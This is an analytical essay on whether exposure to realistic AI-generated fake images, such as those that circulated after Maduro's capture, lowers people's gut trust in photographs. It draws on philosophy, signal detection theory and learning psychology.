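# Does Exposure to Realistic Fake Images Reduce People's Gut Trust in Photographs?

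## The question and the argument that viewers will adapt

A realistic fake image is a picture that looks like a camera's record of something that did not happen as shown. People have made such pictures for almost as long as photography has existed, first with scissors and in the darkroom, and later with editing software such as Adobe Photoshop. Now anyone can make one by typing a sentence into an AI image generator. Many commentators expect the growing number of these pictures to make people warier of photographs in general, as they believe Photoshop did. This expectation covers both what people say when asked about photographs and their gut trust, the quick, unreflective impression that a photograph shows something that happened.

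### A photograph of a capture

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro and his wife. President Trump announced the operation that morning, but the US government released no picture of Maduro for some hours. In the meantime, an AI-generated image circulated that showed him with his hands behind his back, between soldiers in fatigues who held his arms. One soldier's uniform had the letters DEA (Drug Enforcement Administration) on it. Tuquero (2026) reported in *After Nicolás Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* that the X user Ian Weber, a self-described AI art enthusiast, had made the image with Google's AI tools. The conservative activist Benny Johnson posted it on Facebook, where his post drew 14,000 shares.

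The picture also spread widely in Europe. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes*, found one Spanish post on X with 2.6 million views. The official account of the Portuguese party Chega shared the image, a Polish member of the European Parliament reshared it with a political caption, and several online outlets published it as a real photo. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) describes a version with added grain and a date stamp, perhaps to make it look more authentic.

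Later that day Trump posted an actual photograph of Maduro on board a US warship, in a grey tracksuit with eye shields and ear defenders. A viewer might already have scrolled past Weber's picture, and perhaps past another fake that put Maduro in white pyjamas on a military cargo plane. The question is how seeing many such pictures affects that viewer's reaction to the next photograph. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst whom Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien interviewed, thinks that a viewer who has seen Maduro in five different outfits may conclude "it must all be fake". The same viewer might instead have seen the tracksuit photo as plainly real, with no more hesitation than people would have felt about a photo twenty years ago.

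### Why photographs count as evidence

People came to treat photographs as evidence because a camera records the light from whatever is in front of the lens, whether or not the photographer has noticed what is there. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) sets out the contrast philosophers usually make between photographs and drawings. A drawing shows what the artist believed was there or chose to include, so anyone who relies on it is relying on the artist's skill and honesty. A photographer can choose the moment, crop the frame and pose the sitters, but cannot add a stranger to the background just by believing one was there. A stranger who was in the frame will appear in the picture even if the photographer never saw them.

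So a photograph can contradict a witness, which provides a check that testimony cannot provide for itself. Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that audio and video recordings regulate what people say to one another. Others can use a recording to check a claim later, and speakers who know that one may exist have a reason to tell the truth.

Habgood-Coote thinks this relies too much on the camera. On the rival view, which the philosopher Dominic Lopes developed for still photographs, trust rests on a social practice: newsrooms and working photographers follow certain norms, and photo-manipulation in those settings "is unprofessional, and is punished". If photographs deserve trust because cameras record light, then fakes that look camera-made weaken the case for trusting any picture. But if they deserve it because of the conduct of the people who publish them, fakes from anonymous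 accounts need not make a photo in a newspaper with a picture desk less trustworthy. Both accounts concern when trust is justified, though, and a viewer can have the impression that a photograph shows something real without any reason for it, or keep that impression after the reason no longer holds.

### Doctored, generated, deepfaked

Some fakes are doctored photographs, real photographs that someone has altered by hand or with editing software. In January 2026 the White House shared a photograph of a protester arrested in Minneapolis that someone had altered to add tears and darken her skin. Poynter (2026) reports that millions saw it on X.

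An AI-generated image has no such photograph underneath. A machine-learning model trained on an enormous number of existing pictures computes the image, usually to fit a written request. Examples include Weber's Maduro and the airport security officer in a face-covering veil in Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows TSA Agent In Face-Covering Veil Scanning Passenger At Airport* (2026), a fact check from early December.

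The word "deepfake" can apply to either kind of image, and writers use it loosely. *Deepest Fakes* (2026), a law review article, applies it to audiovisual media in which deep learning combines faces, voices and other elements. Habgood-Coote's definition covers any video produced by a recording device and a deep learning system together, and Habgood-Coote accepts the odd result that a photo from a camera with AI autofocus would count. For questions about trust, the most useful definition is an AI-made or AI-altered video, recording or image of a person appearing to do or say something they did not. By that definition, Weber's picture is both an AI-generated image and a deepfake. The White House picture is a doctored photograph, and it is also a deepfake only if the editing tool used AI.

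Images that combine a real photograph with AI-generated content are now common. In October 2026 a TikTok account posted a photo of Trump walking with John F. Kennedy Jr., who died in 1999. According to Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (2026), it derives from a real photo, published in June 2025, in which Trump appears without Kennedy. Because it began as a real photo, it belongs with doctored photographs, even though AI was used to alter it.

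How a fake was made affects how people can detect it. The Kennedy picture has an original, so a fact-checker can put the two side by side and any reader will see the difference at once. That isn't possible with a wholly generated picture, which has no original. The fact-checkers who exposed Weber's image relied on SynthID, a watermark that Google's tools embed and Google's software can detect, but that a person looking at the picture on a phone can't see.

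Old or unrelated photographs with false captions are a related problem. After Maduro's capture, some users shared a picture of a US soldier posing with a hooded prisoner. Chopra (2026) noted in *AI and outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro capture* that it dated from 2003 and showed Saddam Hussein. Such a picture is a genuine record of something else, so it is not a fake image in the sense used here, but a person who falls for one and finds out may draw much the same lesson as from a fake.

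### The adaptation argument

The expectation that viewers will grow wary usually comes as a single sentence, something like "people have seen so many fakes that they no longer believe pictures". It packs in four separate claims about what happens to a person:

1. Exposure: people see many realistic fake images.
2. Discovery: they learn that these images were fake.
3. Spread: they extend the lesson from those images to photographs in general.
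4. Depth: they come to feel the doubt as well as say it, so that photographs strike them differently at first glance.

Therefore gut trust in photographs falls.

The premise that people are exposed to realistic fakes looks the safest of the four. NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, identified seven fabricated or misrepresented images and videos about the Venezuelan operation, which together drew more than 14 million views on X in under two days. But a view is one showing of a post to one account, so a few heavy users can generate many views. The premise would be false if realistic fakes made up only a small share of the pictures most people see, or if the fakes they saw were mainly obvious jokes, like the clips of Maduro and Trump dancing in the Oval Office. Obvious jokes don't teach people to distrust photographs, because people never mistake them for photographs.

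Discovery would be false if people mostly scroll past fakes without finding out. Experiments can measure how often viewers spot a fake unaided, but the Maduro case shows why even an attentive person might never be corrected. Chiara Vercellone, an analyst at NewsGuard, told AFP that visuals of this kind are hard for fact-checkers to expose because they often "approximate reality". US forces really had captured Maduro, so someone who believed Weber's picture ended up with a true belief about the news and a false one about the uniforms, and little else they read that day would have contradicted it. Undiscovered fakes may even work against the argument. A person who saw a hundred fakes and found out about three would have had three experiences that taught distrust, and ninety-seven in which a picture looked real and nothing went wrong.

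Distrust learned from a fake image may not spread to photographs in general. A person might doubt only that picture, that account, anything on X, or dramatic pictures of breaking news, and still trust a cousin's holiday photo as much as before. Doubt can also depend on what viewers want to believe. Hagin describes people who dismiss genuine videos as AI "because they don't want them to be true". These people have an excuse to reject unwelcome evidence, but will probably go on accepting other evidence as before. This is a real harm, but it isn't a fall in trust in photographs as a class.

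The Depth premise would be false if people learned to say "that could be AI" while pictures still struck them as real. This would not be strange, since audiences jump at a film monster even though they know it is a man in a rubber suit. Of the four premises, this is the one we can learn least about from everyday observation, because we mostly observe what people say, and surveys also record what people say. A poll could accurately record that most respondents say they no longer trust photographs and still give us very little evidence about how they react in the first half-second of seeing one.

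The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. Gut trust could still fall for another reason. For example, news stories about fakes could make people wary even if they have hardly seen any.

### Who expects what

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has given the best-known recent forecast that viewers will adapt. In a post on Instagram and Threads on 31 December 2025, quoted in part by TechSpot, he wrote that it was no longer safe to assume that photographs and videos were largely accurate, and that "it's going to take us years to adapt". He predicted that people would move from "assuming what we see is real by default, to starting with skepticism", and would pay attention to who was sharing a picture and why. He expected the change to be uncomfortable, since people are genetically predisposed to believe their eyes. Checking who shared a picture is a deliberate habit that people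 can take up, but starting from scepticism sounds more like a change in the first impression itself. The predisposition Mosseri described is a reason to think that this second change will come slowly, or may not come.

Jeffrey Westling, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, cited Photoshop as a precedent. In *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and Deepfakes*, a statement to the House intelligence committee, Westling (2019) recalled that in 1990, the year Photoshop went on sale, Newsweek warned that governments with something to hide would soon have no need to worry about photographers. According to Westling, people came to mock clumsy edits, readers learned what the software could do from scandals over retouched magazine covers, and publishers tried to win back trust with codes of ethics. In a remark that appears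 in R Street Institute's *How to counter deepfakery in the eye of the digital deceiver* (2020), Westling said Photoshop never became the "death of trust" largely because "people broadly became aware of the technology".

Westling's claim about Photoshop differs from the common argument that it proves viewers grow suspicious of pictures. In the Techdirt essay *Deep Fakes*, written some months before the congressional statement, Westling grants that some people still fall for manipulated photos, but credits awareness with teaching people to use other indicators, above all the trustworthiness of the source. That is adaptation in considered belief, meaning what a person concludes about an image after thinking about it. Photographs could still look as convincing as ever. The claim also comes close to denying that distrust spreads, because a reader who sorts pictures by source has not turned against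 photographs in general. Whether the history went as Westling tells it is a separate question.

Others agree that viewers will adapt but fear the result. The journalist Franklin Foer, whom Habgood-Coote quotes, predicted in 2018 that fabricated videos would create "new and understandable suspicions about everything we watch". He considered this a disaster, though it is much the same change in viewers that Mosseri considers healthy scepticism. Poynter, a journalism institute, ranks the loss of trust in real evidence as a greater danger than the fakes themselves.

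The opposite expectation is that people will keep believing images, and that repetition will make fakes more convincing. People tend to judge a statement truer when they have seen it before, an effect that *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes as robust across ages and kinds of content. In *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of images. They showed participants genuine and AI-generated images, then asked them to judge the credibility of a set that mixed those images with new ones. Participants found the repeated images more credible, whether genuine or AI-generated.

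In University at Buffalo's *AI is intensifying a 'collapse' of trust online, experts say* (2026), Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the university, observes that people are quicker to trust those they already know, including celebrities and politicians. Lyu expects AI likenesses of these familiar people to fool more viewers as the likenesses improve.

These two expectations can both be right because they concern different pictures. Grinfeld and colleagues showed people the same image again, while the adaptation argument is about how seeing many different fakes affects people's response to a new photograph. Someone who saw Weber's picture six times that Saturday might have found it more believable by the sixth time and still have examined Trump's photo from the warship more closely.

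## Gut trust and considered belief

The Depth premise is that viewers come to feel doubt as well as say it. This assumes that the doubt people feel can differ from the doubt they express. Testing the premise requires defining both precisely enough for an experiment to detect a change in one without a change in the other.

### What counts as gut trust

A viewer has gut trust in a picture if, at first sight and before they weigh any reasons, it strikes them as showing something that happened. They need not think "this is real". Most people who scroll past a news photo never consider whether it is genuine and go straight to thinking about the event, such as how tired Maduro looks. This is the ordinary form of gut trust. Gut trust comes in degrees, since a picture can look slightly off before anyone can say why. The adaptation argument is about a person's gut trust in photographs as a class,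 which is how readily and how strongly they respond this way across all the photographs they see.

Considered belief is what a person concludes about a photograph after checking details such as the hands, reading the caption or remembering who posted it. It usually agrees with gut trust, and is often only a first impression that nobody challenged. But a fact-check gives a person reason to drop a considered belief at once, and the picture may still look as real as it did before.

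Trust in the source is distinct from both gut trust and considered belief. A reader who trusts a newspaper's photo editors may conclude that an odd-looking photo they published is genuine, yet refuse to believe a lifelike picture from an anonymous account. The source can also affect the first impression, because the account's name usually appears beside the picture. An experiment on gut trust therefore has to remove the source or keep it constant.

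Gut trust is also different from emotional response. A drawing of a drowned child can upset people who don't take it for a record of anything, while people can trust a passport photo at a gut level and feel nothing.

### Lines, slime and a shared photo

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which are ordinary on one line and reversed on the other. The line with the reversed arrowheads looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both and knows they are equal. The definition of gut trust also allows for an impression that the viewer rejects. A viewer who knows that Ian Weber made the picture of Maduro with AI tools may still see a captured man between two soldiers. But while measuring the lines doesn't change how they look, years of meeting fakes might change how photographs look. If gut trust were by definition immune to learning, the adaptation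 argument would fail without any experiment.

Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, discusses the philosopher Kendall Walton's example of Charles, who watches a horror film in which a green slime turns towards the camera and speeds up. Charles shrieks and clutches his chair, though he knows throughout that he is in no danger. His reaction is quick and involuntary, like gut trust, but he is reacting to something that seems to be coming at him now. He has no sense that a camera recorded a real slime destroying the earth, and a cartoon slime might have had much the same effect. So a flinch or a racing heart is poor evidence of gut trust.

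Someone may say "all photos are fake now" and an hour later share a photo of a flooded street as news. This shows gut trust only if the picture struck them as real and they shared it for that reason. They may instead have trusted the friend who posted it, not cared whether it was true, or meant the remark only as a complaint about the internet. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, would describe such a person as in between believing and not believing what they said, because their judgment when they speak differs from the belief that shows in how they generally act and react. If that is right, there may be no fact about which of the two is the real belief, and a researcher has to record the remark and the reaction separately.

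### Accepting first and doubting later

People's first impressions may differ from their conclusions because the mind accepts information before checking it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert took this idea from Spinoza. In the Spinozan view, understanding a claim already involves accepting it, and rejecting it comes afterwards and takes effort. Gilbert contrasted this with a view he attributed to Descartes, in which a person first understands a claim and then accepts or rejects it as a separate step.

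Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested this by interrupting people. Participants read statements about the meanings of Hopi words, such as "a tica is a fox". Each statement stayed on the screen for eight seconds, and then the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials, participants also had to respond as fast as they could to a tone, which distracted them from the label. Later they tried to recall which statements had been true. For true statements, they were right 55% of the time without an interruption and 58% with one. For false statements, the interruption reduced their accuracy from 55% to 35%. Gilbert took this to mean that the interrupted participants had accepted the statement and had not reached the step of "unbelieving" it. A second experiment, with smiling faces that were either sincere or insincere, showed the same pattern.

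If photographs work like this, a viewer accepts every picture at first, and any doubt comes later. The strict version of this view is a serious problem for the adaptation argument, because no number of fakes could lower gut trust if acceptance happens before anything the viewer has learned can affect it. Experience could only make the rejection quicker. Mandelbaum (2014) defends a view about this strong, on which background beliefs don't at first affect belief formation, and people generally believe what they hear even when they know it is false.

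But the strict version, that people automatically accept whatever they understand, has not held up well. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, noticed that learning that a tica is not a fox tells you nothing about what it is, whereas learning that somebody does not own a television does tell you something about them. They repeated the interruption experiment with 20 students, using statements of both kinds about people in photographs. Interruption damaged students' memory that a statement was false only when its falsehood was uninformative. In a second experiment, 16 students read a statement and then decided as fast as possible whether a string of letters was a word. If acceptance were automatic, a statement of unknown truth should speed up their recognition of related words as much as a true one does. But they took 626 milliseconds to recognise a related word after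 a true statement, 698 after one whose truth they did not yet know, and 721 after a false one. The samples are small, but the result is hard to reconcile with automatic acceptance.

Later and larger studies point the same way. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, repeated the Hopi experiment in a preregistered study and varied how plausible the statements were. The bias towards "true" disappeared for implausible statements, which participants seemed to register as false from the start. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, questioned the measure itself. People who have forgotten a label have to guess, and if they tend to guess "true", their answers will look like automatic acceptance. Using a statistical model that separates memory from guessing, they found that 208 participants remembered "true" and "false" labels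 equally well, whether most of the claims they saw were true or most were false.

The Spinozan view still has some support. In *Processing of veracity cues*, which used connected accounts of events, people mistook information labelled false for true more often than the reverse. That fits a milder claim that people tend to accept information, especially when distracted, but less so when it is implausible. Apart from Gilbert's experiment with smiling faces, though, these studies tested whether people accept sentences, and a photograph may well be harder to doubt than a sentence. The milder claim still allows gut trust to fall, because experience could in principle change what seems plausible in a photograph. It also suggests that doubt would develop sooner for implausible images, such as Trump and Maduro dancing in the Oval Office, than for plausible ones, such as Maduro between two soldiers.

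### Alief

Gendler's explanation depends mainly on association and much less on the order of steps. Gendler coined the word "alief" for a mental state in which a trigger brings on a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act together, because past experience has linked them. Visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass platform that extends 70 feet from the rim, believe wholeheartedly that the floor will hold, but they also alieve something like "Really high up, long long way down. Not a safe place to be!" People who set their watches five minutes fast also rely on alief. They know the real time, but seeing the watch still makes them hurry.

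The case most relevant to pictures comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin. Participants watched an experimenter pour ordinary sugar into two bottles, then labelled the bottles themselves. They were reluctant to use sugar from the one they had labelled as cyanide. In a follow-up, the label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", with the word "not" in front of a skull and crossbones, and people still hesitated, though somewhat less. The word and the skull were enough to cause this, even though nobody believed or even imagined that the bottle held poison. Gendler concludes that alief involves no acceptance at all, which Gilbert's account does not allow. A caption reading "this image is not real" might fail to remove a picture's effect for the same reason, but experiments would have to test this.

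According to Gendler, people cannot change their aliefs at will or shed them when the stakes rise, but they can get used to things. Someone who crossed the Skywalk every day might stop hesitating, because new associations would replace the old ones. On this account, gut trust in photographs could fall, but being told about fakes would do little. It would take repeated experiences that changed what people associate with photographs.

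*Against Alief* argues that the concept faces a dilemma. If an alief can have content that is true or false, such as "that bottle holds poison", it looks like an ordinary belief, because beliefs also bring feelings and readiness to act. Someone who believes there is a tiger in the bed is already afraid and about to run. If an alief contains only associations between ideas, it can't explain the cyanide case, because participants hesitated over one particular bottle and "cyanide, dangerous, avoid" doesn't specify what to avoid. Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, asks what is gained by bundling the parts together when they seem to cause one another in sequence, with the sight of the drop producing the anxiety and the anxiety producing the hesitation. Nagel also thinks Gendler draws the boundary of belief too tightly. People recognise a friend's face automatically, and it would be strange to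 deny that they then believe their friend is there. Albahari (2014) keeps alief as a real category, but one that explains less than Gendler hoped.

The objections seem to me partly right, but they mostly don't undermine the idea of gut trust. "This happened" can be true or false, so gut trust is more like recognising a friend than like vertigo, and it may simply be a fast belief that slower thinking can overrule. The idea doesn't require a new category of mental state, only that people's quick reactions sometimes conflict with what they sincerely say, which all these writers accept.

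### Four ways to measure trust

When people answer a survey about how much they trust photographs, they have to sum up their own habits in words, so the answer is a considered belief about themselves. They may also know that a sceptical answer sounds less gullible. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) shows how much such answers can differ from behaviour. Two groups judged whether images were real or AI-generated, one group with everyday scenes and the other with more specialised ones. Afterwards the researchers asked which answer they leaned towards when they could not decide. In the everyday group 70% said "AI", and in the other group 89% did. Yet both groups had mistaken AI images for real ones much more often than the reverse. The everyday group had correctly identified 80% of the real images but only 58% of the AI ones, and the other group 79% and 40%.

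Both results can be true. The question was about images that left people undecided, but many of the AI images they mistook for real may never have raised a doubt. Surveys are therefore likely to miss gut trust, because people can't report the times it didn't occur to them to wonder whether an image was real.

In real-or-fake studies, people judge particular pictures instead of answering a general question. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), each participant judged 20 images of the kind that might serve as legal evidence, half of them authentic. They answered "real", "synthetic" or "unsure", rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and gave reasons. They chose "unsure" in only 146 of 2,720 responses. But the researchers had told them beforehand that some images might be AI-generated, as studies of this kind usually must, and that warning leads people to look for flaws. *We are not able to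 identify AI-generated images* (2025) found that people did barely better than chance with portraits even in conditions that favour careful inspection, and it suggests that such images succeed in everyday life because people pay less attention there. Real-or-fake ratings therefore measure how people judge when they are looking for fakes, which is close to considered belief.

Fast judgements are a closer measure of gut trust, because a viewer who sees a picture for a fraction of a second and must answer at once has little time to look for flaws such as extra fingers. But the viewer is still thinking about authenticity before the picture appears. Psychologists who study reading avoid this problem with the "epistemic Stroop task". Participants read a statement one word at a time and say only whether the last word is spelled correctly. The statement's truth is irrelevant to the task, yet people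 take longer to say "yes" after an obviously false statement. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, used the task with 84 people and claims on disputed scientific issues. False claims slowed the "yes" responses when they went against a reader's own beliefs, while true and false claims that suited those beliefs produced no significant difference. A version for photographs could time how long people take to say whether a picture contains a car. A viewer whose gut trust had fallen might hesitate over ordinary photographs even if no one had mentioned fakes.

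Researchers can also ask about the event without mentioning the picture, for example whether soldiers led Maduro away by the arms, or what their uniforms said. Someone who answers "DEA" to the second question has taken a belief about the event from Weber's image, whatever they think of AI pictures in general. The questions ask about details because a person could have learned of the capture itself from any headline. The answers show what people took from a picture, but they mix the first impression with everything people read or thought afterwards.

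### Suspicion without discernment

Suppose a viewer judges 100 real photographs and 100 fakes before and after a period of exposure to fakes. Before, they call 80 of the real photographs and 40 of the fakes real. Afterwards, they call 60 of the real photographs and 20 of the fakes real. They now catch 20 more fakes but wrongly reject 20 more real photographs, so their accuracy stays at 70%.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in the study of perception, separates the two things that accuracy runs together. It assumes that each picture gives the viewer some amount of evidence that it is real. The amount varies from picture to picture, in a bell curve for real photos and another of the same width for fakes, and the curve for real photos sits higher. The viewer answers "real" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Let H be the share of real photos called real and F the share of fakes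 called real. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ (d-prime) is the distance between the two curves, and it measures discernment, or how well the person tells real images from fakes. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and it measures response bias, or how much the person favours one answer overall. With these formulas, a negative c means the person leans towards "real" and a positive c means they lean towards "fake".

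| | Before exposure | After exposure |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| z(H) | 0.842 | 0.253 |
| z(F) | −0.253 | −0.842 |
| d′ | 1.095 | 1.095 |
| c | −0.294 | +0.294 |

Discernment stays at about 1.10 while the criterion moves from about −0.29 to +0.29, so the viewer has become more suspicious but no better at telling real from fake. If the viewer had learned something about fakes, F would have dropped to 0.20 with H still at 0.80, and d′ would have risen to about 1.68. Accuracy stays at 70% only because half the pictures were fake. If 95 of every 100 pictures were real, the same change in the viewer would cut accuracy from 79% to 61%.

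Applying the formulas to the averages in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* gives a c of about −0.32 for the everyday group and −0.54 for the other, so the group with more people who said they leaned towards "AI" actually leaned further towards "real". People showed almost no bias in either direction in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), where they were right about 85.7% of real portraits and 84.7% of AI ones. One of the AI models in the same test, Claude Opus 4.8, leaned strongly towards "AI": it caught 96.2% of the AI portraits but accepted only 31.8% of the real ones.

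Discernment can improve without much added suspicion. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a training session in which analysts saw 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, a mix that might have biased them towards answering "AI". Their d′ rose by 0.36, while their criterion moved towards "AI" by only 0.12, which could be chance. (That study and the portrait study count "AI" as the signal, which reverses the sign of c.) However, analysts in training get an explanation with each example, unlike people scrolling through a feed.

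General suspicion would shift c in a real-or-fake test, but a shift in c does not establish that gut trust has fallen. In the worked example, the threshold moved by about 0.59 standard deviations. This could happen if the viewer saw photographs just as before but had become more careful about saying "real". The answers would be the same if the threshold had stayed put and every picture, real or fake, had come to look 0.59 standard deviations less real to the viewer. The Depth premise needs this change in how pictures look. To tell the two explanations apart, an experiment needs a measure that caution about saying "real" doesn't affect, such as how long the viewer takes to say whether there is a car in the picture.

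## Habituation and the other ways exposure can change a response

Habituation, the psychological term for getting used to something, has little to do with belief, though people who expect viewers to adapt often say that we will get used to fake images. Other kinds of learning could lower trust in photographs, but some require the viewer to find out that a picture was fake, and some wear off.

### What habituation is

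Habituation is the weakening of a response when the same stimulus keeps coming and nothing follows from it. For example, someone who sleeps beside a ticking clock soon stops noticing it. Thompson and Spencer listed nine features of habituation in 1966, which *Characteristics of Habituation*, a Florida State University course handout, summarizes. The response usually drops quickly at first and then levels off. It recovers if the stimulus stops for a while, and it weakens faster when the stimulus is faint or frequent. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin and colleagues, 2009) updated the list after a 2007 meeting of habituation researchers. It made substantial changes to only a few features and added a tenth, that some habituation is long-term. In the version reproduced in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014), long-term means hours, days or weeks.

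Habituation spreads to similar stimuli but not to very different ones, so the person who sleeps through the ticking clock still wakes when the phone rings. It also differs from fatigue, because a slamming door can make the ticking noticeable again, which would not happen if the sleeper's ears had tired. Psychologists call this recovery dishabituation.

### A weaker reaction is not disbelief

A person who sees many fakes could habituate in several ways. The tenth picture of a politician in handcuffs would surprise them less than the first, and the tenth picture of a bombed street might upset them less. They might also stop reading the labels that platforms put on AI-generated images. Tech Policy Press' *AI disclosure labels risk becoming digital background noise* predicts this by comparing the labels to cookie banners, which many people now click away without reading. It is a commentary and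 does not measure how people respond to AI labels.

There is good evidence that people tune out security warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues had 102 students download and rank phone apps every weekday for three weeks, from an app store the researchers had secretly built. They told the students to reject apps that asked for alarming permissions, such as permission to delete the user's photos. The share of these risky apps rejected fell from 87% to 55% among students whose warning always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warning kept changing in appearance. Students heeded the warnings more after a day or more without them, as expected from the list of habituation's features.

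At the end, the students rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for harmless ones. They may partly have been repeating the instructions. Still, they had stopped paying attention to the message even though they continued to believe that an app that deletes photos is dangerous.

Repeated exposure can also weaken an emotional response while making a claim more believable. Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, texted news headlines to 607 people for 15 days. The headlines included false ones about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and some of these appeared many times. On the sixteenth day, on scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the repeated wrongdoing as slightly less unethical than new wrongdoing (79.40 against 80.85), mainly because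 it made them less angry, and as more likely to be true (51.12 against 47.33). Both effects are small, and the study used text. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Repeated Exposure to News Headlines Makes Behavior Seem Less Unethical*, Pillai hopes to do similar work with images and video.

Emotional reactions to pictures don't fade completely either. The late positive potential is an electrical brain response that is larger for emotional pictures than for neutral ones. Mastria, Ferrari and Codispoti (2017), in *Emotional Picture Perception*, note that in several studies this response shrank overall when people saw the same picture repeatedly, but remained larger for emotional pictures than for neutral ones.

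A defender of the adaptation argument could reply that gut trust is itself a response and might habituate too, with each lifelike picture giving a little less of the feeling that this happened. But that wouldn't explain why fakes in particular should lower trust, because habituation doesn't depend on whether the pictures are fake. People had seen enormous numbers of real photographs before AI image generators existed, most of them with no consequences for the viewer. If repetition alone wore away the impression that a photograph shows something real, those photographs should have worn it away already, and fakes would add little. The defender would need to identify a kind of learning that depends on whether a picture is real.

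### Extinction and the rate of fakes

A dog that has learned to expect food at the sound of a metronome will salivate when it hears one. If the metronome keeps sounding and no food comes, the dog eventually stops salivating, which psychologists call extinction. This differs from habituation, as when a sleeper stops noticing a ticking clock, because the metronome used to predict food and the clock never predicted anything. With photographs, the cue is that a picture looks as if a camera took it, and the viewer has learned to expect that the scene took place. Finding out that such a picture was fake is like hearing the metronome and getting no food.

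The Rescorla–Wagner model, a classical model of this kind of learning, puts the process into an equation. In simplified form:

ΔV = k(λ − V)

V, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how strongly the viewer expects a camera-like picture to show something that happened, and ΔV is the change in V after one picture. λ is 1 if the viewer has no reason to think the picture was fake, and 0 if they find out that it was. The learning rate k is higher for more striking events.

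Suppose V starts at 1 and k is 0.1, an illustrative value. One discovered fake lowers V to 0.9. Each uneventful picture after that closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after 20 of them V is back to about 0.99. An undiscovered fake also counts as uneventful, so it restores trust as much as a real photograph does. In the long run V hovers around the share of pictures that the viewer has not found to be fake. Someone who sees 1,000 pictures, 100 of them fake, and finds out about three would end up with V near 0.997, though only 90% of the pictures were real. If the Exposure premise holds but the Discovery premise does not, this model predicts no fall in trust.

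The model also wrongly predicts that enough discoveries in a row would erase the old expectation. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, a response can return after extinction simply because time has passed, because the animal meets the food (or whatever the cue used to predict) again, or because the animal goes back to the place where it first learned the response. Researchers call the last of these renewal, and *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* notes that they have found it in humans, rodents and pigeons.

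*From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* explains why this happens in people who have lost a fear through treatment. The feared thing keeps its old meaning and gains a second one, safety, and the surroundings help determine which applies. In an unfamiliar and ambiguous setting, the first meaning tends to apply. For photographs, the first meaning is that the scene happened, which most people learned in childhood. If the comparison with fear holds, distrust is more fragile than trust, and someone who learned distrust on X might trust pictures as readily as ever on a new app.

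In base-rate learning, the viewer estimates how common fakes are and applies that estimate to each new picture. A viewer could lose trust in photographs after reading that a platform is full of AI-generated pictures, without ever having been fooled by one. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* describes experiments by Orchinik and colleagues that fit this account. Participants who saw mostly true information were more likely to mistake false items for true ones, and those who saw mostly false information were more likely to mistake true items for false ones. The second group showed the general suspicion that the criterion c measures.

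The viewer who caught three fakes in 1,000 pictures would greatly underestimate how common fakes are. Someone who follows several fact-checking accounts might greatly overestimate it, because almost every picture there is false.

### Learning to see the flaws

In perceptual learning, practice changes what a person can pick out. *How we learn to like* gives the example of someone who cuts only pine trees for several months and comes to recognise pines easily. Similarly, a viewer who has studied many AI portraits might come to notice an odd sheen on the skin before thinking about it.

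Perceptual learning matters for the Depth premise because it can change how things look as well as what people say about them. According to *Specificity of tilt illusion reduction through perceptual learning*, studies have found that it can reduce several illusions, including the Müller-Lyer illusion, which persists even after people measure the lines. So experience can change how a picture looks, though this may take practice and not just information.

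Perceptual learning is often long-lasting, but *The time course of stimulus-specific perceptual learning* notes that it is also partly specific to the stimuli a person trained on. This seriously limits its usefulness when each generation of image models removes the flaws of the last. Learning to look for extra fingers helps very little with a generator that draws hands correctly. Viewers also need to know which pictures were fake. Otherwise, they might notice that some portraits have smoother skin than others without knowing what the difference means. Participants in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* improved only slightly over repeated sessions, so even regular practice may teach little when the flaws are faint.

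### Suspicion that needs a trigger

The communication researcher Timothy Levine developed truth-default theory to explain when people suspect a lie. As he puts it in IAI's *When to believe lies*, people tend to believe others "unless suspicion, skepticism, or doubt is actively triggered". Until then, they don't consider whether the other person is being honest. The trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, a claim the listener already knows to be false, or a warning from someone else. Levine considers this trust worth the occasional deception, since most of what people tell one another is honest and believing it lets them communicate efficiently.

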